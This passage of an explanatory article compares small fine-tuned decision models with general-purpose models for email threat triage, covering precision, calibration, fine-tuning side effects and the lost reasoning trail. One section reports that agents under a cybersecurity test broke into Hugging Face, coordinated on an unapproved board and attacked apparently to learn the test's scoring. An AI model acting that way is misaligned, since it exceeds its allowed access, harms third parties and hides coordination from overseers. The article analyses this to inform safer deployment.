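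Abnormal cares most about how many attacks a model catches when 99% of the emails it flags are attacks, because a false alarm removes a message somebody needed. A small open decision model called kev-4b caught 7% of attacks. After Abnormal spent about $200 fine-tuning it on 60,000 examples, it caught 66%. The general-purpose Claude Sonnet 5.5, at its highest setting, caught 50%. The uncertainty ranges for the fine-tuned model and Sonnet overlap, so the small model may not be better, but it is much cheaper. On a broader score that combined several tasks, larger models generally did better and the general-purpose ones led.

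The outputs were equally restricted throughout, so the jump from 7% to 66% came entirely from better decisions. The 99% precision would be lower in an ordinary inbox, because Abnormal calculated it as if half of all email were attacks, and acknowledges that the real share is far lower. Catching 66% of attacks at 99% precision in that even mix means wrongly flagging about 0.67% of legitimate messages. If 1 email in 100 is an attack, then out of 10,000 emails the same model would correctly remove 66 attacks and wrongly remove about 66 legitimate messages, so about half of its alarms would be false.

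The same fine-tuning made the model worse at naming the type of attack. Its score on that task fell from 68 to 37, and it began to label most fraudulent business requests as scams. Abnormal had never asked for the type of attack in its training examples, and the company suspects that training improved one answer but worsened the other. An auditor who retested only the skill the developer meant to improve would have approved the new version.

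Software often acts on the model's probability that an email is an attack, for example by deleting the email above 90% and sending it to a person between 50% and 90%. This works only if about nine in ten emails marked 90% are attacks. Jev was the best calibrated of all 40 models, which supports one of TypeSafe's main claims, and the small open decision models were the worst. Abnormal concludes that calibration depends on the model, not the interface. A vendor ran the test on invented emails, but it included rival products and reported a failure of its own fine-tuned model.

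Restricting a model to labels also has a drawback. A chat model can write out reasons for its answer, and a reviewer can at least look for mistakes in them. Neely admits that this text may not describe what the model actually computed, but calls it the only audit trail that outsiders have. Losing it may not matter much for sorting spam, but a hospital that has to explain to a family why the software classified a patient as routine would probably miss it.

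### When general-purpose agents leave their task

General-purpose models have produced a kind of failure that a classifier can't. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR found that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's scoring worked.

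The triage classifier could not do any of this in the same test, because it cannot run code, open a network connection, leave a file or send a message to another copy of itself.

That is because of the interface, not the model's size. GPT-6 Luna is a general-purpose model, but it can't break into a company either when it can return only a yes, a no or a score to a program. A small distilled model with a command line and an internet connection would have the means to attack something, though it might lack the skill. A hospital that wants to prevent this kind of incident should first check what the model is connected to.

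The incident is also weak evidence about how often agents misbehave. These agents were taking a test about hacking, and there is no count of comparable runs from which to calculate a rate. A break-in at a well-known company attracts investigators, whereas a missed case of sepsis is discovered only if somebody looks for it, as the researchers in Michigan did.

Restricting a model to fixed outputs doesn't protect people once another program acts on those outputs. Companies sell decision models largely for use inside agents, where, according to Mynavi News, the models repeatedly decide whether to continue, try again or ask a person. Suppose the permitted answers are "refund the customer", "close the account" and "ask a human". The model can't choose any other action, but it can wrongly close thousands of accounts an hour. An auditor can at least read the whole list, find out what the program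 does after each answer, and remove "close the account" if nobody could undo it.
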